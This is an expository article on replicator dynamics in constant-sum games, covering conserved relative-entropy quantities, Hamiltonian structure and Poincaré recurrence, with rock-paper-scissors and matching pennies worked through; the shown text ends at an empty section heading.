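# Conserved Quantities and Lyapunov Functions in the Replicator Dynamics of Constant-Sum Games

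## What are replicator dynamics, constant-sum games and Lyapunov functions?

Replicator dynamics are a differential equation from evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviours spread when the success of each depends on what everyone else is doing. The growth rate of a strategy's share equals the strategy's payoff minus the average payoff, so strategies that earn more than average gain share and those that earn less lose it. Biologists apply the equation to inherited behaviour in animals, and computer scientists know it as the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights, a widely used learning algorithm.

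Many of the best-studied examples of replicator dynamics are constant-sum games, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. In these games, the shares of the population playing each strategy often never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, too much rock favours paper, the spread of paper favours scissors, and the spread of scissors favours rock. The three shares circle around an even split forever, without spiralling in or out, because a certain function of the shares stays constant.

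### One population

Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs to play rock-paper-scissors, and each member always plays the same move. The loser pays the winner one dollar, and a tie costs nothing. Let $x_R$, $x_P$ and $x_S$ be the shares of rock, paper and scissors players in the population. A rock player earns $x_S - x_P$ on average, a paper player $x_R - x_S$ and a scissors player $x_P - x_R$.

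For a general game a square table of payoffs $A$ does the same work. Its entry $a_{ij}$ is what strategy $i$ earns against strategy $j$, so strategy $i$ earns $(Ax)_i=\sum_j a_{ij}x_j$ against a population with shares $x$, and the population as a whole averages $x\cdot Ax=\sum_i x_i(Ax)_i$. The replicator equation is

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,[(Ax)_i - x\cdot Ax],$$

where the dot stands for the rate of change over time.

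Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, brought this equation into the study of animal conflict and derived it from exponential growth. Suppose the number $n_i$ of individuals using strategy $i$ grows at rate $r_i$. The total $N$ then grows at the average rate $\bar r$, and the share $x_i=n_i/N$ grows at rate $r_i-\bar r$, because the growth rate of a quotient is the numerator's growth rate minus the denominator's. The derivation also makes two biological assumptions, that payoff measures reproductive success and that offspring use their parent's strategy.

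In a population that is half rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, rock earns −0.1, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2, and the average is zero. The share of paper therefore grows at 30 per cent per unit of time, while rock shrinks at 10 per cent and scissors at 20 per cent. The share of scissors starts to grow once paper overtakes rock.

Two features of the equation matter later. A share that starts at zero stays at zero, since the equation describes copying and nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses. And in the ratio of two shares the average payoff drops out:

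$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_i}{x_j}=(Ax)_i-(Ax)_j .$$

Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the replicator dynamics in 1983, borrowing Richard Dawkins's word "replicator" for anything that makes copies of itself and varies in ways that affect how many copies it makes. *A Survey of Replicator Equations* (Sigmund, 1984) describes how four fields had by then reached the same mathematics independently. Population geneticists had known a special case since the 1930s, and ecologists, students of animal behaviour and chemists modelling the self-copying molecules that preceded life each had their own version.

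### Several populations

Matching pennies does not fit the one-population picture. Two players each show a coin. The matcher wins a dollar if the coins agree and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. The two roles have different aims, so each needs a population of its own. Equally, each role can belong to one person who plays a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities, one for every available action. The mathematics is the same under either reading. With any number of players the equation becomes

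$$\dot x_{ia} = x_{ia}\,[u_i(a,x_{-i}) - u_i(x)].$$

Here $x_{ia}$ is the share, or probability, of action $a$ for player $i$, and $x_{-i}$ is the mixes of the other players. The first term in the bracket is the expected payoff of action $a$ against those mixes, and $u_i(x)$ is player $i$'s average payoff.

For matching pennies let $x$ be the matcher's probability of heads and $y$ the mismatcher's. The equation reduces to

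$$\dot x = 2x(1-x)(2y-1),\qquad \dot y = 2y(1-y)(1-2x).$$

When the mismatcher shows mostly heads, the matcher drifts towards heads. Once the matcher shows mostly heads too, the mismatcher drifts towards tails. The matcher follows, the mismatcher drifts back towards heads, and the cycle repeats.

The replicator equation can also be derived without a population. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) starts from a learning rule called exponential weights, under which each player $i$ keeps a running total $y_{ia}$ of what each action $a$ would have earned so far and plays $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{y_{ia}}$. Differentiating the logarithm of that probability with respect to time gives the action's current payoff, from the running total, minus the player's average payoff, from the normalising sum. This is the replicator equation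 above.

With several populations, the payoff of a player's action depends only on what the others do, whereas in a single population it depends on the population's own mix. Rock-paper-scissors can be played in both settings. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) explains that one population playing against itself behaves like two players who start from identical mixes, because the symmetry of the game keeps the mixes identical. These starting points have measure zero in the two-player game, so a theorem that holds for almost every starting point there need not hold for the one-population game, which needs its own proof.

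### Interior equilibrium and indifference

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of mixes, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own mix. It is interior if every strategy has positive probability.

At an interior equilibrium $p$, all of player $i$'s actions earn the same payoff, $u_i(p)$. A player's average payoff is a weighted average of what the separate actions earn, so if one action in use earned less than another, the player could gain by moving some probability from the worse to the better, and $p$ would not be an equilibrium. In matching pennies, the matcher is indifferent only if the mismatcher shows heads half the time, and vice versa, so both players show heads with probability $1/2$ at equilibrium. The matcher's equilibrium probabilities are therefore the ones that make the mismatcher indifferent between heads and tails. In rock-paper-scissors, each action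 has equilibrium probability $1/3$.

At an interior equilibrium all strategies earn equal payoffs, so every bracket in the replicator equation is zero and the equilibrium is a rest point. Conversely, every interior rest point is a Nash equilibrium. A rest point need not be attractive, however. *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2011) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move with probability one third, every mix has an expected payoff of zero, so a player has no reason either to leave the equilibrium mix or to keep to it. Once the player has left it, the opponent has a reason to leave it too.

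### Constant sums, and payments that change nothing

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same number at every outcome. If that number is zero, the game is zero-sum, as in both running examples. For one population playing a symmetric game, zero-sum means $a_{ij}=-a_{ji}$, so $j$ loses whatever $i$ wins from it. Gains and losses inside the population then cancel, so the average payoff $x\cdot Ax$ is zero for every mix $x$, and the replicator equation simplifies to $\dot x_i = x_i(Ax)_i$.

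The distinction between zero and some other constant turns out to be harmless. Suppose somebody pays player $i$ an extra amount $c_i(x_{-i})$ that may depend on what the others do but not on player $i$'s own action. Every action of player $i$ then earns $c_i$ more, so the average rises by $c_i$ as well, and

$$[u_i(a,x_{-i})+c_i(x_{-i})]-[u_i(x)+c_i(x_{-i})]=u_i(a,x_{-i})-u_i(x).$$

Two games that differ only by payments of this kind are strategically equivalent and have the same Nash equilibria and trajectories. *Decomposition of games* (2019) calls a game that consists only of such payments "nonstrategic".

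Any constant-sum game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, obtained by subtracting the constant from one player's payoffs. Some games that do not look constant-sum are also strategically equivalent to zero-sum games. Suppose that in matching pennies the matcher gets an extra five dollars whenever the mismatcher shows heads. The payoffs then add up to five at some outcomes and zero at others, but both players play exactly as before.

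In the one-population setting, the equivalent operation is adding a constant to every entry in a column of $A$. Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2025), in *On Zero-sum Game Representation for Replicator Dynamics*, prove that two payoff tables with constant entries produce the same dynamics if and only if they differ by a constant in each column. They also show that if the entries may vary with the state of the population, every replicator system with polynomial payoffs has a zero-sum table that generates it, including systems that converge steadily to a rest point. An average payoff of zero in every state is therefore not enough by itself to make play cycle.

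### Conserved quantities and Lyapunov functions

Few replicator equations have closed-form solutions, so the usual approach is to find a function of the state that behaves simply along trajectories, even if the trajectories themselves are complicated.

A conserved quantity is a function whose value stays constant along every trajectory. Sigmund shows that the product $x_Rx_Px_S$ is conserved in rock-paper-scissors with one population. The population from the earlier example starts with a product of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, so it can only visit states where the product is 0.03. The product is 1/27, about 0.037, at the equilibrium and zero on the edge of the state space, where some strategy is extinct. The population can therefore never reach the equilibrium, and no strategy can die out. The set of all states that share one value of the function is called a level set, and the population always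 stays on the one where it started.

How much a conserved quantity restricts the motion depends on the dimension of the state space. With one population and three strategies, its level sets are closed curves, so the curve nearly determines the path. With two separate players of rock-paper-scissors, the state space has four dimensions, and fixing the value of one conserved quantity still leaves three dimensions in which the state can move.

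A Lyapunov function only rises, or only falls, along every trajectory. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player can give the other 15 dollars at a cost of 5 dollars. Players who refuse earn 5 dollars more than those who give, whatever the mix of the population, so by the ratio rule the number of refusers per giver grows by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, in each unit of time. This ratio is a Lyapunov function. It rules out cycles, because the ratio would have to fall for a trajectory to return to its start. In this case it also shows that the population approaches a state in which nobody gives.

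Hofbauer and Sigmund's *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) defines a Lyapunov function as one that never decreases along trajectories, whereas textbooks on stability usually require one that never increases and has its minimum at the equilibrium. Multiplying by −1 converts one convention into the other. Whether the change is strict matters more. If a function strictly increases along trajectories except at rest points and peaks at an interior equilibrium, or strictly decreases and has its minimum there, nearby trajectories converge to that equilibrium. If the inequality is not strict, a function that stays constant along trajectories also satisfies it, so a conserved quantity is the limiting case.

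### Relative entropy

The function that appears most often in both roles is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an equilibrium mix $p$ and a current mix $x$ it is

$$D(p\,\|\,x)=\sum_a p_a\log\frac{p_a}{x_a}.$$

The relative entropy $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/x_i)$ is zero only when $x=p$, and it grows without limit as any strategy that $p$ uses dies out. In rock-paper-scissors, $p$ is a third each. At the mix $x=(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, the ratios $p_i/x_i$ are 0.667, 1.111 and 1.667, and their logarithms are −0.405, 0.105 and 0.511. The relative entropy is a third of the sum of these logarithms, or 0.070. It is 1.98 at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and 3.51 at (0.998, 0.001, 0.001).

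Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, interpret $D(p\,\|\,x)$ as the information gained in moving from a hypothesis $x$ to a hypothesis $p$. Someone who believes a coin is fair and then learns that it landed heads gains $\log 2$, or one bit. Relative entropy resembles a distance in some respects, but it is not symmetric. When $p$ is a third for each of three strategies, $D(x\,\|\,p)$ is only 0.99 at $x = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ and cannot exceed $\log 3$, about 1.10. The order matters for the dynamics because only $D(p\,\|\,x)$ goes to infinity as $x$ approaches the boundary, so a bound on it keeps every strategy's share away from zero.

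Relative entropy suits the replicator equation because the equation sets the rate of change of $\log x_a$ to strategy $a$'s payoff minus the average payoff. Expanding the logarithm gives $D(p\,\|\,x)=\sum_a p_a\log p_a-\sum_a p_a\log x_a$, where the first sum is constant, so relative entropy falls exactly when the product $\prod_a x_a^{p_a}$ rises. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979) use the product in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, while Harper (2009) uses relative entropy in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*. Their theorems agree for an interior equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors the product is the cube root of $x_Rx_Px_S$, so relative entropy is conserved exactly when $x_Rx_Px_S$ is.

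### The puzzle of the third player

The central result is that in every two-player constant-sum game with an interior equilibrium, the replicator dynamics conserve the sum of the two players' relative entropies to that equilibrium. Nothing in this statement seems specific to two players, since a three-player game can also have an interior equilibrium and payoffs that add up to zero at every outcome, and its players' relative entropies can also be summed.

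But the proof does not carry over, and the sum can change over time. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that some facts about two populations extend to any number, but others "go wrong for N ≥ 3", which they attribute to payoffs no longer being linear. Legacci and colleagues remark that only very special classes of games have a constant of motion. A three-player game can have a constant sum and an interior equilibrium without belonging to one of those classes.

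## Why does a two-player constant-sum game have a conserved quantity?

The conserved quantity is a weighted sum of logarithms. Its time derivative is zero because one player gains what the other loses and because every strategy earns the same payoff at an interior equilibrium.

### One population

Let $A$ be the payoff table of a zero-sum game for one population, so that $a_{ij}=-a_{ji}$, and let $p$ be an interior equilibrium. The replicator equation sets the rate of change of $\log x_i$ to strategy $i$'s payoff minus the average payoff. Multiply each rate by $p_i$ and add over all strategies:

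$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_i p_i\log x_i=\sum_i p_i\,[(Ax)_i-x\cdot Ax]=p\cdot Ax-x\cdot Ax .$$

This much holds for any payoff table. The term $p\cdot Ax$ is the average payoff the equilibrium mix would earn against the current population, and $x\cdot Ax$ is the population's own average payoff. The sum therefore rises when the equilibrium mix would earn more than the population and falls when it would earn less.

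In a zero-sum game both terms are zero. The average payoff $x\cdot Ax$ is zero because gains and losses cancel in pairs. For the other term, the relation $a_{ij}=-a_{ji}$ gives $p\cdot Ax=-x\cdot Ap$. The payoff $(Ap)_i$ of strategy $i$ against the equilibrium mix is the same for every $i$, so it equals the average $p\cdot Ap$, which is zero. So $x\cdot Ap=0$ for every mix $x$, and the weighted sum of logarithms never changes. Relative entropy is a constant minus this sum, so it never changes either.

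In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium mix earns a third of $(x_S-x_P)+(x_R-x_S)+(x_P-x_R)$, and everything in it cancels.

The logarithmic sum is constant even if some entries of $p$ are negative. Alishah and Duarte (2015), in *Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games*, use the term "formal equilibrium" for a list of numbers that add up to one and equalise the payoffs, where some of the numbers may be negative. Suppose players hold a high, middle or low card for life, and the higher card wins a dollar. The numbers $(1,-1,1)$ equalise the payoffs, so $x_Hx_L/x_M$ is a conserved quantity, although the high card takes over the population. If the three cards start with equal shares, this ratio stays at 1/3 while the low and middle cards both dwindle, approaching one low-card player for every three middle-card players. A conserved quantity keeps strategies from dying out only if all the weights are positive,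 as they are at an interior equilibrium.

A game with several interior equilibria has a conserved quantity for each of them. For example, suppose four strategies are arranged in a ring, each beating the next and tying with the one opposite. Any mix of the form $(s,t,s,t)$ is an equilibrium, so $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$ are both constant.

### The orbit from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)

The population that starts with half rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors keeps the product of its shares at 0.03 and its relative entropy at about 0.070 for ever. The fixed product limits how far any single strategy can rise or fall. If one share is $s$, the other two add up to $1-s$, and their product is largest when they are equal, at $(1-s)^2/4$. The product of all three can therefore be 0.03 only if

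$$s(1-s)^2\ \ge\ 0.12 .$$

The left side is zero at $s=0$, rises to $4/27\approx0.148$ at $s=1/3$ and falls back to zero at $s=1$. It equals 0.12 at $s\approx0.177$ and $s\approx0.519$, so every share stays between these two values.

The population reaches both limits. Rock's payoff is $x_S-x_P$, so rock stops growing or shrinking at the moment when scissors and paper are equally common, which is exactly when the inequality becomes an equality. The curve on which the product equals 0.03 contains no rest point, and the population travels all the way round it:

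| Moment | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Scissors lowest | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0.177 |
| Paper highest | 0.240 | 0.519 | 0.240 |
| Rock lowest | 0.177 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| Scissors highest | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.519 |
| Paper lowest | 0.411 | 0.177 | 0.411 |
| Rock highest | 0.519 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

After its peak, rock declines and the population passes through its starting point again.

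The same calculation gives much looser limits for a population that starts close to the edge. From (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), a strategy's share can fall to about 0.0004. The share never reaches zero under the equation, but a real population of a thousand would quite possibly lose the strategy at that point.

### Two populations

Now let player 1 have mix $x$ and payoff table $A$, and player 2 mix $y$ and table $B$, where $b_{ji}$ is what player 2 earns with action $j$ against action $i$. The game is zero-sum if $B=-A^{T}$, meaning that $b_{ji}=-a_{ij}$. Let $(p,q)$ be an interior equilibrium and $v=p\cdot Aq$ player 1's payoff there. The calculation for one population gives, for each player separately,

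$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_i p_i\log x_i=p\cdot Ay-x\cdot Ay,\qquad
\frac{d}{dt}\sum_j q_j\log y_j=q\cdot Bx-y\cdot Bx .$$

The zero-sum condition turns the second expression into $-x\cdot Aq+x\cdot Ay$. Add the two, and the terms $x\cdot Ay$ cancel:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big[\sum_i p_i\log x_i+\sum_j q_j\log y_j\Big]=p\cdot Ay-x\cdot Aq .$$

At the equilibrium, player 2 is indifferent between actions, so player 1's mix $p$ earns $v$ against every $y$. Player 1 is also indifferent, so every $x$ earns $v$ against $q$. The right side is therefore $v-v=0$.

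Each player's relative entropy is a constant minus that player's logarithmic sum, so $D(p\,\|\,x)+D(q\,\|\,y)$ is conserved as well. The separate rates are instructive:

$$\frac{d}{dt}D(p\,\|\,x)=x\cdot Ay-v,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}D(q\,\|\,y)=v-x\cdot Ay .$$

The sum of the two players' relative entropies is conserved because, by this measure, a player earning more than the equilibrium payoff moves away from the equilibrium mix at the same rate as the opponent approaches it. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives the derivative of this sum for any game between two populations. The derivative is minus the total amount by which the equilibrium mixes would outperform the current ones, and this total is zero in a constant-sum game.

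In matching pennies, the conserved quantity is equivalent to the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two players' probabilities of heads. Suppose the matcher starts at 0.8 and the mismatcher at 0.5. The product is $0.16\times0.25=0.04$, the matcher's relative entropy is 0.223 and the mismatcher's is zero. The mismatcher drifts towards tails and wins as it does. When the matcher returns to 0.5, the mismatcher must be at 0.2 to keep the product at 0.04, so the mismatcher's relative entropy is now 0.223 and the matcher's is zero. Then the matcher starts winning, and the relative entropy transfers back to the matcher.

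A second argument for why the summed relative entropy is conserved when the game has an interior equilibrium uses time reversal. In any zero-sum game, with or without an interior equilibrium, $p\cdot Ay$ is at least $v$ and $x\cdot Aq$ is at most $v$, so the sum never increases. Reversing the sign of every payoff makes the replicator dynamics run backwards along the same paths. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) points out that an interior equilibrium remains an equilibrium of the reversed game, because the inequalities that define it are all equalities. The sum therefore never increases in either direction of time, so it must be constant.

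### Shifted and rescaled payoffs

The proof does not require the payoffs to sum to zero. Adding a constant to a column of a payoff table leaves the trajectories unchanged. A constant-sum game is a zero-sum game with constants added to columns in this way, so it has the same conserved quantity.

The players may also value the stakes differently. Let $B=-cA^{T}$ for some positive number $c$, again up to column shifts, so that player 2 loses $c$ dollars whenever player 1 wins one. Player 1's logarithmic sum still changes at the rate $v-x\cdot Ay$, while player 2's changes at $-c\,(v-x\cdot Ay)$. Weights of $c$ and 1 make the two cancel, and

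$$c\sum_i p_i\log x_i+\sum_j q_j\log y_j$$

is constant. In matching pennies with $c=3$, the mismatcher plays for three dollars and the matcher for one, so the payoffs add up to −2 at some outcomes and +2 at others. Play cycles all the same. From the earlier start the matcher still swings between 0.2 and 0.8, but the mismatcher, who responds three times as strongly, now swings between about 0.07 and 0.93.

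Hofbauer and Sigmund give a test for rescaled zero-sum games that is unaffected by column shifts. For two actions of each player, $i$ and $k$ for player 1 and $j$ and $l$ for player 2, the number $a_{ij}-a_{kj}-a_{il}+a_{kl}$ measures how far player 1's preference between $i$ and $k$ depends on player 2's choice between $j$ and $l$. A game is a rescaled zero-sum game if, for some constant $c$, the corresponding number for player 2 is $-c$ times player 1's for every choice of actions.

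When each player has two actions, there is only one such number per player, so a suitable ratio always exists unless one of the numbers is zero. This is why Dubey and colleagues can reduce every game of this size to a rescaled zero-sum game when the ratio is negative, or to a partnership game when it is positive. With three actions each, there are four independent numbers per player, and the ratio between the players' corresponding numbers must be the same for all four, so most games have no suitable ratio.

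Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, illustrates the two-action case with Richard Dawkins's battle of the sexes, a conflict between males and females over the burden of raising young. Males are either faithful or philanderers, and females are either fast or coy, meaning that they insist on a long courtship. Males do better being faithful when females are coy and philandering when females are fast. Females do better being fast when males are faithful and coy when males philander. The game is not constant-sum, since a couple can do well or badly together, but it still passes the test, and the shares of the four types cycle around an interior equilibrium.

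### Partnership games

If $B=cA^{T}$, again with $c$ positive, the players win and lose together. Player 2's logarithmic sum now changes at the rate $+c\,(v-x\cdot Ay)$, in the same direction as player 1's. The conserved quantity is therefore a difference,

$$c\sum_i p_i\log x_i-\sum_j q_j\log y_j ,$$

or, in terms of relative entropy, $c\,D(p\,\|\,x)-D(q\,\|\,y)$ up to sign and a constant.

Conserving the difference between the two relative entropies does not confine play, because both can grow without limit while their difference stays fixed. In a version of matching pennies where both players win a dollar when the coins agree and lose one when they differ, the ratio of $x(1-x)$ to $y(1-y)$ is constant. If both players start by playing heads with probability 0.6, the ratio is 1, and it stays 1 as both probabilities approach one. If one starts at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, the ratio is also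 1, but both move to the equilibrium at one half. The equilibrium is a saddle, which attracts play along one line and repels it along another.

A conserved quantity can thus exist even if the population settles at the edge of the state space. In a constant-sum game, play stays in the interior because the two relative entropies enter the conserved quantity with the same sign. Neither can exceed the fixed total, so no strategy can die out, which is also why play repeatedly returns near its start.

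### The conserved quantity as an energy

Physicists call conserved quantities of this kind energies. In a Hamiltonian system, the state $z$ moves according to $\dot z=J\,\nabla H(z)$, where $H$ is a single function of the state, $\nabla H$ is the list of its partial derivatives, and $J$ is a matrix with $J_{ij}=-J_{ji}$. Along any trajectory $H$ changes at the rate $\nabla H\cdot J\,\nabla H$, which is zero for the same reason that $x\cdot Ax$ was zero above.

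Hofbauer shows that rescaled zero-sum games and partnership games with an interior equilibrium have this form. He uses log-ratio coordinates, $u_i=\log(x_i/x_0)$ for player 1 and $v_j=\log(y_j/y_0)$ for player 2, where action 0 of each player serves as the reference. The average payoff drops out of such ratios, so $\dot u$ depends only on player 2's mix and $\dot v$ only on player 1's. For a rescaled zero-sum game the steps are short:

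1. By the ratio rule, $\dot u_i=(Ay)_i-(Ay)_0$. This difference is zero at $y=q$, so it can be written as $\dot u_i=\sum_{j\ge1}M_{ij}(y_j-q_j)$, with $M_{ij}=a_{ij}-a_{0j}-a_{i0}+a_{00}$.
2. Let $F=-\sum_j q_j\log y_j$. In the new coordinates its derivative with respect to $v_j$ is exactly $y_j-q_j$, so $\dot u=M\,\nabla F$.
3. In the same way, with $G=-\sum_i p_i\log x_i$ and $B=-cA^{T}$, player 2's equation becomes $\dot v=-c\,M^{T}\nabla G$.
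4. Put $H=cG+F$. Then $\dot u=M\,\partial H/\partial v$ and $\dot v=-M^{T}\,\partial H/\partial u$, which is a Hamiltonian system.

The energy $H$ is the weighted sum of the two relative entropies, plus a constant. In matching pennies, $M$ is the number 4, and close to the equilibrium the equations become $\dot u\approx v$ and $\dot v\approx -u$. These are the equations of a weight on a spring, with the matcher's log-odds of heads as its position and the mismatcher's as its momentum. Small cycles therefore take about $2\pi$, or 6.3, units of time.

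Hofbauer left open whether any other games between two populations are Hamiltonian. For one population, *Poisson geometry in Evolutionary Game Theory* (Legacci, 2020) carries out the construction on the shares themselves, where the entries of $J$ are cubic in the shares.

### Where the function came from

The logarithmic sum is older than evolutionary game theory. In the 1920s the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra studied predators and prey with a pair of equations in which prey numbers $x$ grow at the rate $r-\alpha y$ per head and predator numbers $y$ at the rate $\beta x-s$. The equilibrium is $x^*=s/\beta$, $y^*=r/\alpha$, and the quantity

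$$\beta\,(x-x^*\log x)+\alpha\,(y-y^*\log y)$$

never changes. The equilibrium numbers weight the logarithms here just as $p$ and $q$ do in a game. The extra terms in $x$ and $y$ appear because animal numbers, unlike shares, do not add up to one. Alishah and Duarte describe Volterra's extension to food chains with any number of species. He needed one positive factor per species to make gains and losses balance, and linked the factors to the species' average weights. The factor $c$ in a rescaled zero-sum game has the same function. In 1981 Hofbauer showed that the two subjects overlap completely. Dividing every share by the share of one fixed strategy turns a replicator equation with $n$ strategies into a Volterra system with $n-1$ species, except that time runs at a different speed.

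Also in 1981, Schuster and Sigmund analysed the battle of the sexes in full. Akin and Losert (1984) gave the general result for one population in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-sum games*, which studies the replicator equation with $a_{ij}=-a_{ji}$. Boone and Piliouras credit them with the first invariant for such games, and Hofbauer with the first observation that the dynamics are Hamiltonian. Akin and Losert's intended application was gene conversion, a genetic process in which one version of a gene overwrites another.

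Almost any small change to the equations destroys a Hamiltonian system's closed orbits, so *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-sum games* recommends such models only where conservation is essential to the underlying theory and not a by-product of how the modeller set up the equations. For gene conversion, it prefers a model with separate generations. The same caution applies to rock-paper-scissors, where a slight difference between what winners gain and what losers lose turns the closed orbit into a spiral.

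Hofbauer and Sigmund present the two-population theory in their textbooks *The Theory of Evolution and Dynamical Systems* (1988) and *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics* (1998). The short derivation in log-ratio coordinates comes from Hofbauer's 1996 paper.

### Do other games have stable interior equilibria?

Rescaled zero-sum games can also be described without payoff tables. Hofbauer and Sigmund call an equilibrium a Nash–Pareto pair if the two players cannot both gain by departing from it together. If player 1's new mix earns more against player 2's new mix than the equilibrium mix would, then player 2's new mix must earn less against player 1's new mix than the equilibrium mix would, and vice versa. They prove that an interior equilibrium has this property exactly when the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. Such an equilibrium is stable, meaning that play that starts near it stays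 near it.

They conjecture that no other game between two populations has an interior equilibrium that is both isolated and stable. When each population has only two actions, the conjecture follows from the reduction to zero-sum and partnership games, because the partnership games have saddles.

The evidence for three actions each comes from a long calculation in Hofbauer's 1996 paper. Near an equilibrium where the linear approximation predicts endless cycling, the motion consists of two oscillations with different frequencies. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be their squared amplitudes. Averaged over many turns, and to leading order, they follow

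$$\dot\rho_1=\rho_1(a\rho_1-2b\rho_2),\qquad \dot\rho_2=\rho_2(b\rho_2-2a\rho_1),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the payoffs. Both are zero in a zero-sum game. If $a$ is positive, an oscillation of the first kind alone grows, and if $b$ is positive, one of the second kind does. If both are negative, the two oscillations make each other grow when they occur together in the right proportion. So the equilibrium is unstable whenever neither coefficient is zero, and Hofbauer found that in a typical game neither is. The escape is slow enough that, in his simulations, one had to be patient to see it.

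This settles the question for typical games but not for all of them. A counterexample with three actions per player would need a zero coefficient or two frequencies in a simple ratio. Hofbauer identifies the games with $B=-A$ as a family in which both coefficients are zero. In these games, swapping the players reverses the direction of time. Most of them are not rescaled zero-sum games.

The conjecture appeared as a question in the 1996 paper and was stated formally in 2003. It still seems to be open. Hofbauer has made a similar conjecture about best-response dynamics, in which players switch directly to the current best reply, and *Piecewise Linear Hamiltonian Flows Associated to Zero-Sum Games* (2010) lists that one as unsolved too.

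## What does the conserved quantity say about the long run?

The conserved quantity confines play to one level set but does not determine where on that set play goes. In 1890 Henri Poincaré, while studying three bodies moving under gravity, proved that if a system's trajectories stay bounded and its motion preserves volume, then from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. Preserving volume means that a cloud of starting points may change shape but not size.

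The proof follows a small ball of starting points and marks where it has gone after each unit of time. All these images have the same volume and lie in a region of finite volume, so they cannot all be disjoint. Suppose the images after 5 and 12 units overlap. Running time back by 5 units shows that the image after 7 units overlaps the original ball, so some points have returned. The images of the points that never return to the ball cannot overlap, since an overlap would mean that some of them had returned. By the same volume argument, these points together have volume zero. The argument gives no limit on how long a return takes.

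For the replicator dynamics the natural setting is log-ratio coordinates, in which the edge of the state space lies infinitely far away. Staying within bounds then means that no share approaches zero, and the conserved quantity ensures this. If the summed relative entropy to an interior equilibrium starts at $C$, Boone and Piliouras show that a strategy with equilibrium probability $p_a$ always keeps a share of at least

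$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{C+h}{p_a}\right),\qquad h=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b .$$

For the rock-paper-scissors population that starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the lower bound on each strategy's frequency is 0.03. The true minimum is 0.177, but any positive bound is enough for the theorem.

### Why the flow preserves volume

Let $z_{ia}=\log(x_{ia}/x_{i0})$ be the log-ratios of player $i$, with action 0 as the reference. By the ratio rule,

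$$\dot z_{ia}=u_i(a,x_{-i})-u_i(0,x_{-i}).$$

The right side depends on the other players' mixes, and so only on the other players' log-ratios. Changing $z_{ia}$ while holding everything else fixed therefore has no effect on its own velocity:

$$\frac{\partial \dot z_{ia}}{\partial z_{ia}}=0 .$$

The sum of these derivatives over all players and actions is the divergence of the flow. By Liouville's formula, the volume of a region moving with the flow changes at a rate equal to the integral of the divergence over the region. Here the divergence is zero everywhere, so the region's volume never changes.

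In matching pennies, let $u$ and $v$ be the two players' log-odds of heads, so that $\dot u=2(2y-1)$ and $\dot v=2(1-2x)$. Over a very short time, the first equation moves each point of the plane horizontally by a distance that depends only on its height, as when a deck of cards is pushed into a slant. The second moves each point vertically by a distance that depends only on its horizontal position, and neither movement changes areas.

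This derivation makes no assumptions about the payoffs or the number of players. Hofbauer credits the discovery to Ethan Akin. When each player has a separate population, no interior equilibrium of any game can attract all the play that starts near it, because a ball of starting points would have to shrink to a point. A three-player constant-sum game therefore meets this condition for recurrence, and the only question is whether its trajectories stay bounded.

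Equilibria at the corners of the state space can still attract, since the corners lie at infinity in these coordinates. When two populations play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each population's log-ratio of refusing to giving grows at rate 5, so every point in the plane moves diagonally at the same constant speed. This motion preserves area, but no trajectory returns because the motion is unbounded.

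The long-run behavior also depends on the form of the equation. John Maynard Smith's version of the dynamics divides each population's growth rates by its average payoff plus a constant. Hofbauer notes that this version contracts volume, and that in a constant-sum game every trajectory starting in the interior then converges to the interior equilibrium.

### One population needs a condition on payoffs

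In a single population a strategy's payoff depends on the population's own mix, so the derivatives above no longer vanish. Boone and Piliouras calculate the divergence in log-ratio coordinates as

$$\sum_a x_a a_{aa}-x\cdot Ax ,$$

which is what members would earn on average if each met only its own type, minus what they actually earn. In a zero-sum game both terms are zero.

If the winner at rock-paper-scissors instead receives two dollars and the loser pays one, the first term is still zero, but the average payoff is $x_Rx_P+x_Px_S+x_Sx_R$, which is positive. Volume then shrinks everywhere, and nothing prevents the even split from attracting the population. When two separate players play the same game, volume is constant, so the even split cannot attract them.

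Boone and Piliouras also prove the converse, that a game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game if the flow preserves volume on even one open region, however small. The divergence is a polynomial in the shares, and a polynomial that is zero on an open region has only zero coefficients. Setting the coefficients to zero gives $a_{aa}+a_{bb}=a_{ab}+a_{ba}$ for every pair of strategies. Subtracting $a_{bb}$ from each column $b$ then leaves a table whose entries satisfy $a_{ab}=-a_{ba}$.

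### With and without an interior equilibrium

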